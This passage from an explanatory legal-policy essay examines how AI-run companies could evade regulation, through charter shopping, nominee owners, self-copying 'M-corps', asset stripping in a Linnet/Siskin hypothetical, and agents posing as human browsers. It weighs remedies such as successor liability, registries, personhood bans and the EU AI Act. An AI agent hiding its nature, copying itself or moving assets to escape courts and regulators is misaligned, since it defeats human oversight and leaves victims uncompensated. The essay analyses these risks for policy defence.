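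Under this plan, the company could move to the lax country and exist without a named owner, but American banks and cloud computing providers would have to reject its credentials. It could trade only with people who didn't check them. Within its limits, the plan is sound, because the rule would bind businesses in the host state as well as the charter state. Even a government eager for AI-run companies may keep some safeguards. Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" requires a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

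A company could also avoid the checks by hiding that software runs it. Under the article's proposal, humans would face no new identity checks, so an agent that passed as human would not need a credential. Agents already have a reason to conceal what they are. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five websites refused an agent that declared itself to be AI, and that most of these refusals stopped when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. A trusted credential might give agents a reason to disclose that they are AI, but only if enough websites accepted it.

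Charter competition could return within the United States as well. The article says state registries could handle A-corps, and it mentions a case for a federal registry but doesn't defend one. If states ran the registries and kept the fees, they could compete by checking owners less carefully. A federal registry would prevent that, but an agency can quickly abandon a registry, as the Treasury's exemptions from the ownership register show.

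Nora could also pay someone else to register as the owner. The article doesn't explain how a registry would tell an owner from a nominee, and existing registers and bank checks often can't. The signatures would show which key approved a payment, but not whether the person named as owner had any real power over the software.

### Companies that copy themselves

*How to Count AIs* says it will discuss criminals who switch identities, but its replies to critics address other objections. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute focus on this problem in a December 2026 paper on what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) summarizes their argument.

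Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps chartered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or the EU. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulators can reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one person pretends to be many users, except that each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

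The two researchers also argue that an M-corp would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. A human manager makes the same calculation but also has to consider prison. Prosecutors would struggle to prove what the company intended, because its reasoning could fill millions or billions of documents, some perhaps in a form people can't read.

The copying scenario is a serious objection to the A-corp because it removes the assets that are supposed to deter the software from misconduct. But the scenario assumes that new companies can quickly get bank accounts and customers, and banks could slow the group down by asking who is behind each company.

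Hoel and Aguirre want every company operating in a jurisdiction, wherever it is chartered, to have an identifiable human with real control and responsibility. They also propose a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a license plate, tied to a human supervisor. Both proposals resemble parts of the A-corp plan. The main difference is that an A-corp's human owner could leave the software in charge, while Hoel and Aguirre would require a human to stay in control. They say they haven't settled how far a government can restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human.

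### Making the new company pay the old one's debts

Suppose an AI agent runs Linnet, a Marshall Islands company that sells bookkeeping software in California. Customers sue because Linnet sold their financial records. Linnet has $3 million when the case begins. Before the judgment, the agent forms a Nevada company called Siskin, sends it $2.9 million for nothing in return, gives it a copy of the software and moves the remaining customers to it. The court then awards the plaintiffs $5 million, but Linnet has only $100,000 left.

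The customers can try to undo the payment. Nearly every US state has a version of a uniform law that lets creditors recover property a debtor has moved out of their reach. They can win by proving either that Linnet meant to obstruct them or that it got too little in return and couldn't pay its debts afterward. Under the 2014 version, the rules come from the place where the debtor does business or has its main office, so Linnet couldn't escape them by changing its charter. However, it would be hard to decide where a company with no office is located.

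If the customers succeed, they recover the $2.9 million and whatever Linnet still has. They are still $2 million short, while Siskin keeps earning money from Linnet's old business. To collect the rest, the customers need successor liability, which makes one company responsible for another's debts. A company that buys another's assets normally doesn't take on its debts, but American courts recognize four main exceptions.

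| Exception | What the customers must show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Siskin agreed, openly or by implication, to take on Linnet's debts | The agent would avoid any such promise |
| Merger in fact | Siskin absorbed Linnet's business and owners, and Linnet stopped trading | The owners may be hidden, or there may be none |
| Mere continuation | Siskin is Linnet under a new name, usually with the same owners and managers | Courts have looked for the same people, not the same program |
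| Fraud | The purpose of the transfer was to escape Linnet's debts | The customers must prove a purpose, though the timing would help them |

Fraud looks like the customers' best argument. California also has a rule for defective products, which its Supreme Court adopted in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A company that buys a manufacturer's business and continues the same product line can be liable for injuries caused by products made before the purchase. The rule would probably not cover stolen financial records.

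The case would be harder if Siskin had started with new money and only copied the software. Linnet would still have everything it had, so there might be no valuable transfer to undo. Using the same AI model can't be enough to make Siskin responsible, because thousands of unrelated companies may rent that model. The customers would need to show that Siskin took over Linnet's business, for example by using its customer list, stored memories and instructions.

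An A-corp registry would make this easier if both companies belonged to it. The customers could see whether the two had the same owner, and could tell from the signatures who approved the payment. Courts could then use successor liability to address the copying problem that the article leaves open, treating two companies as one when the same agent has merely changed its name. But if Siskin had a different nominee owner and its own keys, the customers would again have to prove the connection from its conduct.

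### State bans on AI personhood

Several states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI, the most controversial feature of AI-run companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute gives some of the reasons for doing so in *Should AIs be people too?* (2026), where he argues that a firm could have an AI entity make its riskiest decisions and then let that entity fail when something went wrong, and that software could multiply its political influence by copying itself. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

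Under Idaho's 2022 law, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" (*Idaho Legislation*). Laws in Utah and North Dakota also prevent government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, according to SAN. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists Tennessee as another state with such a law and counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

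These laws would do little about Linnet because, as with an AIC, the legal person is the company and not the agent. A clause in the Idaho law preserves the status of corporations and other entities that the state recognized before July 1, 2022. That clause could refer to kinds of company, such as LLCs, or to individual companies that existed by then. Even if it covers only individual companies, no provision strips a newer company of its personhood because software manages it. Linnet wouldn't need to reincorporate to avoid the ban, and Idaho's ordinary laws on fraud and consumer protection would still apply to it.

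The bans may stop an AI agent from owning a company in its own name, but the agent could still control one through an operating agreement or a nominee. *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* calls this "legal personhood by proxy".

*Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports on a more relevant bill in Ohio, which would deny AI systems legal rights as managers, spouses and property owners. The bill could affect a company chartered in Ohio, but if the company moved its charter to Delaware, the internal affairs doctrine would normally let Delaware decide who may manage it. To still cover the company, Ohio would have to make human management a condition of doing business in the state, and courts might resist that as they have resisted California's section 2115.

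ECGI's *Personhood for AI coming to a jurisdiction near you* suggests a compromise for almost fully autonomous companies. The law might allow people to sue them and let them buy insurance, but give them no other rights. This would give victims someone to sue without giving the company a right to spend money on elections. But a company that couldn't own property would depend on insurance to pay victims, so the law would have to make insurance compulsory.

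### Rules that apply whatever the charter

A host state can also regulate what a company does rather than its legal form. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes treating an algorithm as a corporation's employee if the corporation substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The law often holds a corporation responsible for harm its employees cause at work, but it assumes that those employees are human, so companies can reduce their liability by replacing people with software.

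This works well for a company like Larkspur that uses an agent to set prices or handle customers' data. It is less clear whether it works for Linnet, which benefits from its agent but may have no human who controls it. A court could decide that Linnet controls the agent by supplying its computers and money, but the agent itself spends that money. Diamantis's test treats the agent as an employee, so it would have to be broadened to cover a company that the agent runs.

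California already has a narrower rule. Markovic explains that since January 1, 2026, the state's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Slabe would go further by creating a new criminal offense for companies whose AI agents cause harm that the company could have prevented.

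Linnet could not escape any of these rules by moving its charter from the Marshall Islands to Nevada, because the rules depend on the harm it causes. But if Linnet ran out of money, the law of its charter state would often still determine whether its owners had to pay, so a conduct rule can make the company liable yet leave the victims without compensation.

Other laws regulate the developers of AI systems, who usually have more to lose. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As with section 7874 of the tax code, a new charter doesn't change the facts that trigger the rule. But SB 53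 doesn't address who manages Linnet. Arbel and colleagues also observe that it doesn't specify how to attribute an escape when one model runs as millions of copies.

The EU's AI Act also applies regardless of where a company is chartered. It covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, and companies outside the EU that provide or use a system if its output is used in the EU. Its strictest duties depend on what the system is used for. Software that selects job applicants, for instance, counts as high-risk, so a business using it will have to assign competent people to oversee it once those rules apply. Luna, the agent that hired staff for a shop in San Francisco, would then need human oversight to do the same in Paris. In May 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement to modify and simplify parts of the act.

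A developer could avoid the EU rules by staying out of the European market, but not by moving its charter from Delaware to the Marshall Islands. Moving its charter would not exempt Linnet either if it uses a high-risk system in Europe. The act would not require Linnet to name its owner, and it has no general requirement that a human manage the company. If Linnet sold only bookkeeping software, it might face few of the act's duties.

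How much a developer can do also depends on how a company runs its AI model. If Linnet rents the model over the internet, the developer can cut off its access after a court order, and would have to refuse Siskin too if it recognized it as the same customer. If Linnet has downloaded an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can't cut it off. Regulators would then have to find the computers, or persuade the company that houses them to turn them off.
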